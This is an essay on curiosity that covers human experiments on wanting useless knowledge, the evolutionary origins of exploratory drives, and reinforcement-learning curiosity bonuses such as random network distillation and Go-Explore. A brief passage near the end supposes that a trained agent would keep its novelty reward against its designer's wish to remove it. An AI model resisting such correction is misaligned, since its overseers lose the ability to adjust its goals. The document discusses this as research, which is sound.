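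Kang's participants were most curious about questions on which they had a moderately confident guess, and less curious when they had no idea or were nearly sure. The rise in curiosity from no idea to a moderately confident guess fits the theory well, but the fall near certainty fits only if people who are nearly sure no longer notice a gap. FitzGibbon and colleagues describe conflicting results from other experiments, some of which found the strongest curiosity in people who were close to an answer, some in people with middling knowledge and some in people who knew little.

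According to Lau and colleagues, the idea that curiosity is unpleasant also has little direct support. People buy detective novels, which raise a question at the start and leave it unanswered for hundreds of pages. Many are annoyed if a friend gives away the ending, and they would read the last chapter first if they only wanted the answer.

### Savouring and dread

The lottery players, like the student who paid to learn her grade early, may have wanted more time to savour good news. But early news can also be bad, so savouring explains their wish to know only if good news adds more pleasure than bad news takes away. Suppose a player gets 4 units of pleasure from looking forward to a certain prize, and 2 from looking forward to an even chance of it. If she learns the result early, she has an even chance of getting 4 or 0, which also averages 2, so savouring gives her no reason to ask.

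In *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, Iigaya and colleagues (2016) proposed that the pleasant surprise of good news makes the anticipation after it more intense. If so, people should want early news more when the wait for the reward is longer, because they have more time to enjoy the anticipation. The experiments confirmed this prediction. A later brain-imaging study, *The value of what’s to come*, traced the pleasure of anticipation and the liking for early news to the same network of brain regions.

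Savouring also fits some details of the other experiments. In *When knowledge hurts*, people were more willing to accept pain when the lottery was worth more on average, although the news was equally useless at any stake. Bennett's players could win money but never lose it, and the monkeys always got some water. These conditions favour savouring, so such experiments may overstate how much their subjects wanted information for its own sake.

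Savouring and dread cannot be the whole explanation, because people can be curious about possible losses, and dread would usually lead them to avoid such news. FitzGibbon and colleagues describe a gambling experiment in which people grew more curious as the outcome became more uncertain, whether they stood to gain or to lose. They also describe a series of studies in which players inflated a balloon on a screen and had to stop before it burst. Afterwards the players could find out how much more they might have won, and some spent effort, time or money to do so, even though the information was no use to them and made them feel worse. Similarly, someone who is curious about how a magic trick works has only the explanation to look forward to.

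### Relief from not knowing

Bennett and colleagues thought their players wanted to escape a period of uncertainty. They compared two mathematical models of the players' choices. In the first, players valued only money. In the second, they also disliked each moment of uncertainty, to a degree that could differ between players. The second model described 37 of the 40 players better, even after a penalty for its extra parameter.

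This result can't show whether players wanted relief from uncertainty or had a positive wish to know. Bennett and colleagues point out that their model would predict exactly the same choices if it gave players a bonus for information instead of a penalty for uncertainty. With either motive, players would still want knowledge they couldn't use, since relief at having the answer doesn't count as a use of it.

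A different choice could separate the desire for knowledge from the desire to stop wondering. A player who only wanted to stop wondering would be as happy to forget the question as to learn the answer. Experimenters can't make players forget, but they can offer an absorbing distraction, which comes close. If players paid as much for the distraction as for the answer, it would mean they wanted relief rather than knowledge. None of the experiments described here offered that choice.

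### Habit and showing off

People might also ask for useless news out of habit, like the starlings that choose signals that are useless in the experiment because similar signals help them in the wild. An hour in a laboratory is unlikely to break a lifelong habit, so the steady preference of Bennett's players doesn't count against this explanation.

Still, the behaviour is more flexible than a habit. Bennett's players bought less information as the price rose, and the monkeys followed the information when the colours changed meaning. People also weren't just misunderstanding the task, because in the experiment with 565 people, those who correctly reported what the colours meant were the ones who paid more when there was more to learn.

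Social use is harder to rule out for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A person who learns the secret of a card trick can perform it or explain it to friends, and trivia can help win pub quizzes. Lau's participants might have risked a shock partly for that reason. Learning that a lottery paid out 20 cents, a few seconds before everyone could see it, has no such use. The lottery experiments therefore best rule out social use, but they are also the most open to being explained by savouring. Neither savouring a prize nor showing off can explain the results of both kinds of experiment.

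### When information does have a use

People also respond to how useful knowledge is, as Wilson and colleagues (2014) showed in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* with a game called the horizon task. Players choose between two slot machines whose average payouts they don't know. The experimenters dictate the first four choices, so a player may see one machine pay out three times and the other only once. The player then gets either one free choice or six.

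As with the untried lever, what a player learns about the less familiar machine is useful only if more choices follow. Players chose that machine more often at the first free choice when they had six free choices than when they had one. A player who wanted information only for its own sake would be equally drawn to it in both cases. Players with six choices also chose more randomly, which is another way to discover something better.

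The difference between the two conditions measures the instrumental part of human exploration, but it does not show that all exploration is instrumental. Bennett and colleagues note that people in such tasks commonly gather more information than would maximize their earnings, and suggest that people may value information for its own sake as well as for guiding their choices.

### Choosing not to know

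People also turn down information that is free and useful. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) collected many examples in *Information Avoidance*. Investors look at their portfolios less often after the market falls. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, decline a genetic test for it, although the result could help them plan their careers and families.

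I. J. Good's theorem about free information may not apply to these people, because it assumes that getting the information does no harm in itself. A bad result could bring them years of fear, and they take that into account. *How people decide what they want to know* (Sharot and Sunstein, 2020) proposes that people weigh together how information will affect their actions, their feelings and their understanding of the world. Someone may therefore refuse to learn a fact that would help her act and understand, because she expects it to hurt too much.

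People sometimes avoid information, so they don't always prefer knowing to not knowing. But they may still value knowledge for its own sake, just as a dieter may refuse cake she likes. The experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues offers some evidence that people can both avoid information and value it. A few participants disliked early information overall, but most of these disliked it less when it would resolve more uncertainty.

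### A value or an urge?

People will give something up for useless knowledge, but usually not much. In the largest lottery experiment, the price was a fraction of a cent once payments for signals that revealed nothing were taken out. Savouring probably explains some of what is left. But all the results together, from trivia to regrets about a balloon game, are hard to explain unless people sometimes want an answer for its own sake. In that limited sense, the experiments support the idea that people have a terminal desire for knowledge.

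They are much weaker evidence that people judge such knowledge worth having. FitzGibbon and colleagues compare curiosity to a craving. Addiction researchers distinguish wanting a thing from liking it, because a person can crave a drug that no longer gives any pleasure. Curiosity may work similarly, which would explain why players sought news they regretted hearing. FitzGibbon and colleagues cite experiments by Kruger and Evans in which people were keener to hear unpleasant information, such as insulting remarks about themselves, immediately than after a wait.

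That impatience is only weak evidence of a craving, because people also prefer to get money sooner, and few would call the desire for money a passing urge. A better test would have people decide in advance. Lau's participants chose whether to risk a shock just after watching the trick, while the puzzle was fresh in their minds. If they had to choose the day before, those who thought the secrets were worth the risk would still accept it, while those who would only be giving in to an urge might ask not to see the tricks at all.

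## Why would evolution produce a desire for knowledge?

People will risk an electric shock to learn how a magic trick works, though knowing this doesn't obviously help them survive or reproduce. Natural selection spreads traits that lead to more surviving descendants, so we might expect animals to investigate only when it helps them survive or breed.

Animals seem to have at least some desire to explore from the start, rather than acquiring all of it during their lives. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull argued that animals start with a few basic needs, such as hunger and thirst, and learn to like whatever goes along with satisfying them. On this theory, a young rat comes to enjoy exploring because it finds food that way. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes why most psychologists rejected this explanation of curiosity. Children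 explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring brings rewards. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. A learned liking also wears off if the food stops coming, but exploration keeps its appeal. These findings don't show how much of an adult's taste for trivia is innate.

### How a means becomes an end

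In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explains why evolution gave animals many separate desires instead of a single desire to spread their genes. No animal could have worked out what spreading its genes required. An animal that eats fruit in autumn stores fat that helps it survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. The animal knows none of this and eats the fruit for its sweetness. Animals whose brains rewarded sweetness left more young, and each had only to learn where to find sweet things.

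The benefits of exploring can take even longer to arrive. An animal that inspects an unfamiliar gully usually gains nothing, but now and then it finds a water hole that will save its life in a drought years later. It can't calculate what each gully is worth, but a taste for inspecting gullies will spread if animals that have it leave more descendants on average. Yudkowsky regards human curiosity as a store of similar knowledge about what is worth investigating. He thinks certain features of a problem attract our interest because ancestors who looked into such things left more descendants.

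He grants that an animal could in principle do without such drives if it were born knowing the relevant facts and wanting only to spread its genes. It would eat because it knew that starving animals don't breed, and investigate because it knew that investigation is often useful. But natural selection can only change brains in small steps, and brains had been learning from rewards for millions of years before any could plan far ahead. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things their brains already rewarded. Someone who saves for two years to see an eclipse, for example, uses planning to satisfy a desire that evolved earlier.

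So exploration was a means to an end only in the history of the species. Each ancestor explored because it liked exploring, and the liking spread because of effects that none of them had in mind. No ancestor had to begin by exploring for the sake of its descendants and later come to love it for itself.

This also explains why a drive can outlast its usefulness. Yudkowsky's example in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) is the taste for sugar and fat, which led people to the scarcest foods fifty thousand years ago and now leads them to ice cream, whether or not more calories would help them. Similarly, a brain that rewards finding answers can reward learning the name of the seventh dwarf, even if that name will never be useful.

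Yudkowsky offers no experiment to support this story, and people can easily tell a similar one about almost any trait. But researchers can test part of it on computers by giving learning agents different rewards and seeing which agents do best.

### The best reward to start life with

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the idea into what researchers now call the optimal reward problem. It separates two things that engineers usually treat as one. The first is the score by which a designer, or natural selection, judges an agent's whole life, such as the number of meals it eats. The second is the reward from which the agent learns while it is alive. The problem is to find, among all the rewards the agent could have, the one that leads to the highest score on average. In symbols, where *r* is a reward, *h* is the life of an agent that learns from *r*, and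 *F* is the score of that life:

best reward = argmaxᵣ E[*F*(*h*)]

Here "argmaxᵣ" means the *r* that makes the quantity after it largest, and E is an average over the worlds the agent might live in. One option is to reward the agent directly for its score, so the best reward can't do worse than that and may do better.

One of the simulated worlds is a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. Two boxes stand in corners of the grid. Their positions are fixed during an agent's life but may differ between agents. When the agent opens a box, the box stays half-open for one time step. If there is food inside, the agent must eat it at the next step, or the food escapes. An open box has a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. The agent's score is the number of meals it eats.

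In the harder version of this world, a life lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000, so nothing the agent does in the first half of its life can raise its score directly.

Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each with different values for being hungry or full while the boxes were open, half-open or closed. The best one gave the agent 0.5 for having just eaten when both boxes were open, and 0.3 when only one was. Hunger usually reduced its reward by 0.05 a step, but by only 0.01 when a box was half-open. Opening a box therefore improved the agent's reward slightly even if the box was empty. The agent spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, so it had already learned how to open them when the food arrived. An agent rewarded only for having just eaten had to learn at that point that boxes led to food. It also tended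 to wait beside one box for it to close, although going back and forth would usually have brought more meals.

The drive had to have the right strength. Some rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

This agent was rewarded for opening boxes, which is closer to play than to wanting to know something. Singh and colleagues also designed the harder version so that early practice would help later, although the best reward did better than rewards for eating alone even when food was available from the start.

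A second simulated world, in the 2010 paper, involves something closer to curiosity. A bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it can't see until it reaches the worm's square. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Singh and colleagues tried mixtures of two rewards, one for eating and one for doing something the bird had not done recently in that place.

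| The bird's reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps, on average |
|---|---|
| Only for eating | 1.1 |
| None, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Mostly for actions not taken recently, partly for eating | 408.7 |

The bird that was rewarded only for eating did worse than one that moved at random. It learned where it had found food but didn't keep track of where it had just looked, so after its first worm it kept expecting food in the one place where the next worm could not be. The bird with the mixed reward had the same faulty expectations, but it kept moving to places it had not visited recently.

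Singh and colleagues conclude that curiosity is not sharply distinct from desires such as hunger. Like play and exploration, eating and sex are only steps towards leaving descendants, though they are closer to that result.

### Why limited agents benefit from drives

The bird needed its drive because its understanding of the world was flawed. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether other limits also create a need for such a drive. They returned the bird to the corridors and let it see the worm, but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. From some squares, it had to plan eight steps ahead to foresee a meal.

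A bird that could plan at least eight steps ahead did as well as possible when rewarded only for worms. A bird that didn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward was. For birds in between, an added reward for actions not taken recently helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead.

The result makes sense because an agent that can always find the best way to raise its designer's score already does as well as any agent could, so a different reward can't improve on it. Sorg and colleagues only conjecture the general rule that unlimited agents gain nothing from a different reward. According to Singh and colleagues, the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about human desires. If people fully understood how the world worked, wanting only to have as many descendants as possible would serve their genes better than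 wanting food and sex, but without that understanding the reverse is true.

Planning far ahead is not enough. The bird that ate about one worm in its whole life could plan any distance ahead, but its plans relied on a bad picture of the world. Sorg and colleagues compared the mixed-reward bird with one that remembered where it had already looked and used this in its plans. The mixed-reward bird ate about two thirds as many worms as the bird with the better memory, so the drive made up for much of what it lacked, but better memory helped more.

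Sometimes it was more useful for the bird to avoid what it couldn't predict than to seek it out. In another world, the grid had a dark room in the middle where the bird couldn't tell exactly where it was. A bird rewarded only for eating kept going in and coming out on the same side. The best reward included a small bonus for unfamiliar actions and a large penalty for places where the bird's predictions kept failing. A bird with this reward learned to walk around the room and ate more than six times as much.

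Every animal has limited foresight and memory, so natural selection would be expected to favor animals with drives. Which drives help depends on an animal's limits and surroundings, so different species may well be curious about different things. Similarly, an engineer may get better results from a learning machine by rewarding it for exploring as well as for its task. But the benefit should shrink as the machine gets better at planning and at understanding its surroundings.

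### Curiosity found by a search

In these experiments, the search could find a reward for unfamiliar actions only because the researchers had included one among the options. Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, gave the search much more freedom. They suspected that curiosity evolved because it gives young animals experiences that help them later, and they had a computer look for something similar.

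The computer built short programs from up to seven operations, such as storing a memory, comparing two things or training a neural network (a system that learns by adjusting many internal numbers). Each program used observations of an agent to calculate an extra reward for it at every step. Alet and colleagues discarded duplicates and programs that could not work, leaving about 52,000. They tested half of these on an agent in a simulated room and scored each program by how many different squares the agent visited.

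The winning program used only five operations. It trains a network to guess the agent's action from what the agent sees, and gives a large reward when the guess changes a lot from one moment to the next. As far as Alet and colleagues knew, nobody had proposed this before, perhaps because it looked too simple to work. Of the 16 best programs, 13 were versions of it. The best programs also did about as well as hand-designed curiosity rewards at helping agents control two simulated robots, an "ant" and a "hopper".

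The first search can't tell us why curiosity is useful, because it scored programs on exploration itself. A second search provides better evidence. It looked for the best way to combine a curiosity reward with the reward for a real task, landing a simulated spacecraft. The best of 2,500 formulas was roughly

(1 − *t*/*T*) × curiosity reward + (*t*/*T*) × task reward

where *t* is the agent's age and *T* is the length of its life. The agent starts out driven almost entirely by curiosity and ends up driven almost entirely by the task.

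In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) used a neural network to produce an agent's reward, and adjusted the network over many lifetimes to raise the total score on the task. Each agent started life untrained, and only the reward carried over from one life to the next. In one task, an agent had 200 attempts to reach an invisible goal, which stayed in one place throughout the agent's life but moved between lives. The reward came to encourage agents to explore places they were uncertain about, although the researchers hadn't supplied a curiosity reward.

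The learned rewards also worked for other kinds of agent and when actions had different effects, but behaviour copied directly from one agent to another worked poorly. This may be one reason evolution passes on desires as well as fixed behaviour, since a taste for unfamiliar places can still be useful after a species changes how it moves.

More recent results are mixed. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined a task reward with three extra rewards, for causing a change, for reaching unfamiliar states and for being near the goal. Four search methods modelled on evolution set the strength of each extra reward at different stages of training. In a task that involved finding a key and unlocking a door, agents trained with the best method averaged 0.744, compared with 0.668 for agents given only the task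 reward. In a second task, one method scored slightly higher than the task reward alone (0.902 compared with 0.871), but two others averaged only 0.266 because most of their agents failed completely. The methods tested each candidate set of reward strengths in only one training run, so some of the sets they selected may have suited only that run.

In both tasks, the reward for unfamiliar states was the strongest early in training. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba had based the three rewards on stages of human development, in which infants discover that they can make things happen before they come to prefer novelty. The searches did not reproduce that order.

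Curiosity does not always have to fade with age. The bird in the corridors had to keep exploring all its life because the worm kept moving. But a permanent curiosity reward can keep a trained agent from doing what is best for its task, according to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). That is a problem if the agent has already learned everything the task requires.

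### Would the learner keep its curiosity?

These experiments show that a built-in drive can help a limited learner. They don't show that the learner would judge the drive worth having, because none of the simulated agents could think about its own reward. They also don't show that a learner would keep the drive once it could plan well.

Suppose the curious bird had a perfect memory and could work out where the next worm might be. It would no longer need curiosity to eat well. But an action it had not taken in a long time would still give it nearly seven times as much reward as a worm. The bird would use its better memory to get more of that reward, and would probably eat fewer worms than it could. Its designer would want to remove its curiosity, but the bird's own reward would give it no reason to do so.

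Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a calculation of what information is worth. That would make sense if the AI's curiosity were only an inefficient way to get something else it wanted. But if finding things out were one of its ends, the AI would lose something it wanted by making the change.

People have some practice judging their own drives. Few who learn about natural selection decide to devote their lives to having as many descendants as possible, and many remain glad that they enjoy learning. But people don't approve of every drive they inherit. Yudkowsky likes the taste of chocolate but wishes it were less harmful, and says he would accept a redesign of either the chocolate or his biochemistry.

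## How do engineers reward a machine for exploring?

Engineers face a version of evolution's problem when the results they care about are too rare for a machine to learn from. Their standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs through rooms full of traps, collecting keys and treasure. The first level alone has 24 rooms, and a player may need hundreds of precise moves between rewards. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a program pressing buttons at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the first room once every few million.

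If every attempt scores zero, no action looks better than any other, so a machine that learns from reward has nothing to learn from. An engineer could add rewards by hand, such as a point for approaching the key, but would have to do this again for every new game. A curiosity bonus is more general, because the learning system computes it from its own experience:

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity bonus

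The task reward is whatever the engineer cares about, such as the game's score, and the weight β sets how much the bonus counts. The engineer doesn't tell the agent that keys are useful, but hopes that the bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations will lead it to the key often enough to learn that the key brings points.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on *N*, the number of times the agent has been in its present situation:

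bonus = 1/√*N*

The bonus on the *N*th visit is 1/√*N*, so it is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the fourth and 1/10 on the hundredth. The uncertainty in an average of *N* observations shrinks at the same rate, so the bonus roughly tracks how much the agent still has to learn there. J. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proved in 2009 that a bonus shrinking as fast as 1/*N* can leave an agent exploring too little.

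Counting works in a small grid, but a video game hardly ever shows exactly the same picture twice, so nearly every situation would count as new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. They trained a model to give each screen a probability, based on the screens the agent had already seen, and checked how much that probability rose when the model saw the screen once more. One more sighting changes the probability of a rare screen a lot and that of a familiar screen very little. If ρ is the probability before the extra sighting and ρ′ the probability after it, then

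pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose a screen has a probability of 2 per cent. If one more sighting raises this to 2.97 per cent, the pseudo-count is about 2, as if the agent had seen the screen twice in 100 observations. If it rises only to 2.01 per cent, the pseudo-count is about 196.

Bellemare and colleagues first tried pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count was almost zero when the chicken first reached the far side, then rose with the true count but stayed well below it. With a bonus based on pseudo-counts, their agent learned to get through 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points. Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero.

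### Rewarding surprise

Engineers can also have the agent predict what will happen next and give it a bonus for being wrong. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991. An agent usually predicts badly where it has little experience, so the bonus encourages it to visit unfamiliar places.

What the agent has to predict matters a great deal. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. If it had to predict every pixel of the next image, it would keep making large errors and collecting large bonuses, even though the leaves make no difference to anything it does.

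Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module avoids this with two neural networks. The first receives two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. To do so, it describes each screen by a list of numbers, called features. The leaves don't help it guess the action, so the features have no reason to include them. The second network takes the features of the present screen and the agent's action, and predicts the features of the next screen. The bonus is the squared distance between the prediction and the truth, multiplied by a constant:

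bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a maze of nine rooms built from the game Doom. The only reward was for finding a vest, at least 270 steps from the start. An agent without a bonus never learned to find it, and the agent with the module found it every time. An agent with a bonus for errors in predicting pixels also learned the task, but when random noise covered 40 per cent of the view, it did much worse, while the agent with the module still got a perfect score. When the start was 350 steps from the vest, only the agent with the module ever succeeded, in two thirds of its runs. That was only two successes, because Pathak and colleagues ran each method just three times.

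They also checked whether any fluctuating reward would work as well, by rewarding agents with random numbers instead of the bonus. None of these agents reached the vest.

Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, doesn't predict the future at all. One network, the target, turns each screen into a list of numbers. Its settings are random and never change. A second network, the predictor, practises reproducing those numbers on the screens the agent has visited:

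bonus = ‖predictor's numbers − target's numbers‖²

The target's numbers are meaningless, but the predictor gets close to them only on screens similar to those it has practised on, so a large error marks an unfamiliar screen. The target always gives the same numbers for the same screen, so the predictor can learn them, unlike the result of a coin toss. In one game of Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus jumped when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object, and it jumped highest when the agent first picked up a torch.

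### Rewarding what the agent learns

An agent can be badly wrong without learning anything from it. Schmidhuber therefore also proposed, again in 1991, a bonus for learning progress, which Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues developed further in 2007:

bonus = error before − error after

Engineers can give an agent a bonus equal to the reduction in its prediction error. If watching a ball bounce once reduces the error from 10 to 7, the bonus is 3. The bonus is 0 if the agent already predicts the ball perfectly or can never learn to, because its error doesn't change. Measuring how each new experience changes the agent's predictions takes a lot of computation. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a practical way to do it.

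Information gain measures learning by how far an experience changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a switch controls a lamp or does nothing. It presses the switch, the lamp lights, and the agent is now sure. It has gained one bit of information, and would gain none by pressing the switch again. In general,

bonus = Σ P(*h* after) × log [P(*h* after) / P(*h* before)]

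where the sum runs over every hypothesis *h* about how the world works.

This sum is usually impossible to compute exactly for a large neural network, so *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates it. Each internal number in the network has an average and a spread instead of a single value, and the bonus measures how far these shift after each experience. The researchers tested the method on simulated machines rewarded only for success, such as a car that had to rock its way out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal, and those with the bonus did significantly better.

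Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of models, information gain is at most one divided by the pseudo-count, so bonuses based on either one shrink as a situation becomes familiar. Houthooft and colleagues found that information gain is also closely related to Schmidhuber's later proposal to reward an agent for finding shorter descriptions of its experiences.

None of these bonuses depends on whether the information is useful. An agent could gain one bit by learning which of two doors hides the treasure or whether a picture on the wall hangs straight, but the value of information would be large for the first and zero for the second. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes curiosity bonuses as stand-ins for this value, which the usual learning algorithms don't calculate. A bonus helps when it is high for useful information and misleads the agent otherwise.

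### Playing without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a prediction-error bonus alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They recorded the score but never showed it to the agents.

The researchers also hid the end of each game from the agents. An agent that gets a point for every moment it stays alive will score well in some games, such as Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Ending the rewards at death could therefore have given the agent a hint about how to play. With the signal hidden, losing the last life just returned the agent to the start of the game. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well.

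Agents that predicted features like those of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and agents that predicted the output of a random network did so in 70 per cent. Predicting pixels worked badly everywhere. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

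Random play is a low standard, and in a few games, such as Ice Hockey, some curious agents did worse. Burda and colleagues also suggest that curious agents succeed partly because of how games are designed. Designers make games for curious people, so they tend to put rewards where players will find new things. In Breakout, hitting more bricks creates more complicated patterns, which are harder to predict, so an agent looking for surprises also collects points. Few tasks outside games are arranged this way. Checking a thousand invoices, for example, offers little novelty after the first hundred.

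The experiments with random network distillation included a similar test on Montezuma's Revenge. Agents that never received the score consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. Some of these agents reached 6,700 points in their best games, because picking up the keys they needed to enter new rooms also earned points. But their scores didn't stay high, because picking up a key no longer earned an exploration reward once it had become routine.

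### Curiosity together with a score

Most engineers also want the agent to score points. The table shows average scores at the end of training for three kinds of agent that Burda and colleagues compared on six games with rare rewards.

| Game | Score only | Score and prediction error | Score and random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
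| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The method more than tripled the score on Montezuma's Revenge and was the first to beat the average human there without copying human play or reading the game's memory. It made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. With the bonus for prediction error, the agent did worse at Montezuma's Revenge than with no bonus, because it kept returning to a source of randomness it could never learn to predict.

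Even the better bonus did little to make the agent plan ahead. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The last room lies behind two locked doors, so a player has to leave two easier doors shut and save the keys. Opening an easy door brings points at once, and the bonus for saving a key was too small to outweigh them, so the agent finished the level only occasionally.

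### What has overtaken these results

Higher scores were not always due to better bonuses. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm. The newer bonuses brought no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or the other games with rare rewards. In games where exploration was easy, the bonuses sometimes lowered the score, and could do worse than making the agent occasionally act at random.

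In 2020, two systems overtook the earlier curious agents. One was DeepMind's Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), the first learning system to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the Atari collection. It still used random network distillation, but added a second bonus for situations it had not yet met in the current game. The second bonus resets with each new game, so the agent has a reason to revisit rooms it knows well from earlier games. Agent57 also learned 32 ways of playing, with different weights on the bonus, and another part of the system chose among them by score alone. If a less curious way of playing earned more points, Agent57 used it more often.

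The other system, Go-Explore, did much better on Montezuma's Revenge, and it used no curiosity bonus. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argued that earlier agents forgot how to get back to promising places, or took so many exploratory actions on the way that they never arrived. Go-Explore keeps a list of the situations it has reached. It picks one, goes straight back to it and only then explores, adding any new situations it finds to the list. A separate agent then learns from the best routes, in a version of the game with some randomness in the controls.

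Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method under the same rules. When Ecoffet and colleagues also let it keep track of the room, the player's position, the level and the keys, it averaged 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. It could return to an earlier situation by loading a saved game, which a robot in a real kitchen could not do. The team also built a version that walks back instead.

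In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a shelf. Go-Explore quickly found ways to do it. An agent given a bonus for reaching rarely visited situations used the same description of the arm and the object, but it never earned the reward for the task, even with 50 times as much experience, because it didn't learn to grasp the object reliably.

Go-Explore still favors what is new, but only in its search procedure. The agent that finally plays the game learns from the score and the recorded routes, with no reward for novelty.

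### Is the bonus an end or a means?

Engineers use the bonus for exploring as a means of getting a higher score. Few would keep it if the agent could find the key without it.

At each step, the learning algorithm receives a single number, the task reward plus the bonus multiplied by a weight β. Once weighted, a point from the bonus affects the agent's behaviour as much as a point from the task. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point a step by working at its task, or visit a place that earns no task points but gives a bonus of 3. If β is 0.1, the visit is worth 0.3 and the agent does best to work. If β is 0.5, the visit is worth 1.5 and the agent does best to leave its task for as long as the bonus lasts. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) makes the general point that the behaviour with the highest total reward need not have the highest task reward. Although training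 treats the two rewards alike, it doesn't follow that a trained agent wants either of them.

Agents trained with random network distillation often began interacting with dangerous objects once they had collected all the points they could reliably get, so they gave up little by taking the risk. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull and slipped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach, which would keep the bonus high.

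### Bonuses that cancel out

Some extra rewards can never pull an agent away from its task. Suppose an engineer gives a robot a point for each step towards a door. The robot can earn points forever by stepping back and forth, unless it also loses a point for each step away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The engineer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change:

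extra reward = γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step it has to wait. If we ignore the discount, moving from a potential of 2 to a potential of 3 earns 1 point, and going back loses it. With the discount, the extra rewards over an endless task still add up to −Φ(starting situation), because every other term is added once and subtracted once. The agent can't change where it started, so the extra rewards change the total for every course of action by the same amount, and the best course of action, called the optimal policy, stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward can change the optimal policy, unless the engineer knows more about the environment.

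Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a reward has the same effect on some common learning algorithms as changing their starting guesses about which situations are good. The reward is purely a means, like telling a newcomer that the best restaurants are near the harbour. She will look there first, but her taste in food won't change, and she will revise her view if the advice is wrong.

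The 1999 theorem, in its original form, doesn't cover curiosity bonuses. It assumes each situation has a fixed potential, but how new a place is depends on what the agent has already seen.

### Bonuses that fade

Lidayan and colleagues extended the theorem by letting the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced. They proved that an extra reward of this form eventually leaves the optimal policy almost unchanged if the potential can only rise and has a ceiling. One such potential is the amount an agent has learned about a small, stable world, since once the agent knows nearly everything, no behaviour can earn it much more of the extra reward.

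In one example, an agent faced 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers than it would have without a bonus, then settled on the rewarding one. Another agent got a bonus for varying its recent pulls, and this bonus never ran out. That agent kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others, which earned it a higher total, including the bonus, but less of the real reward.

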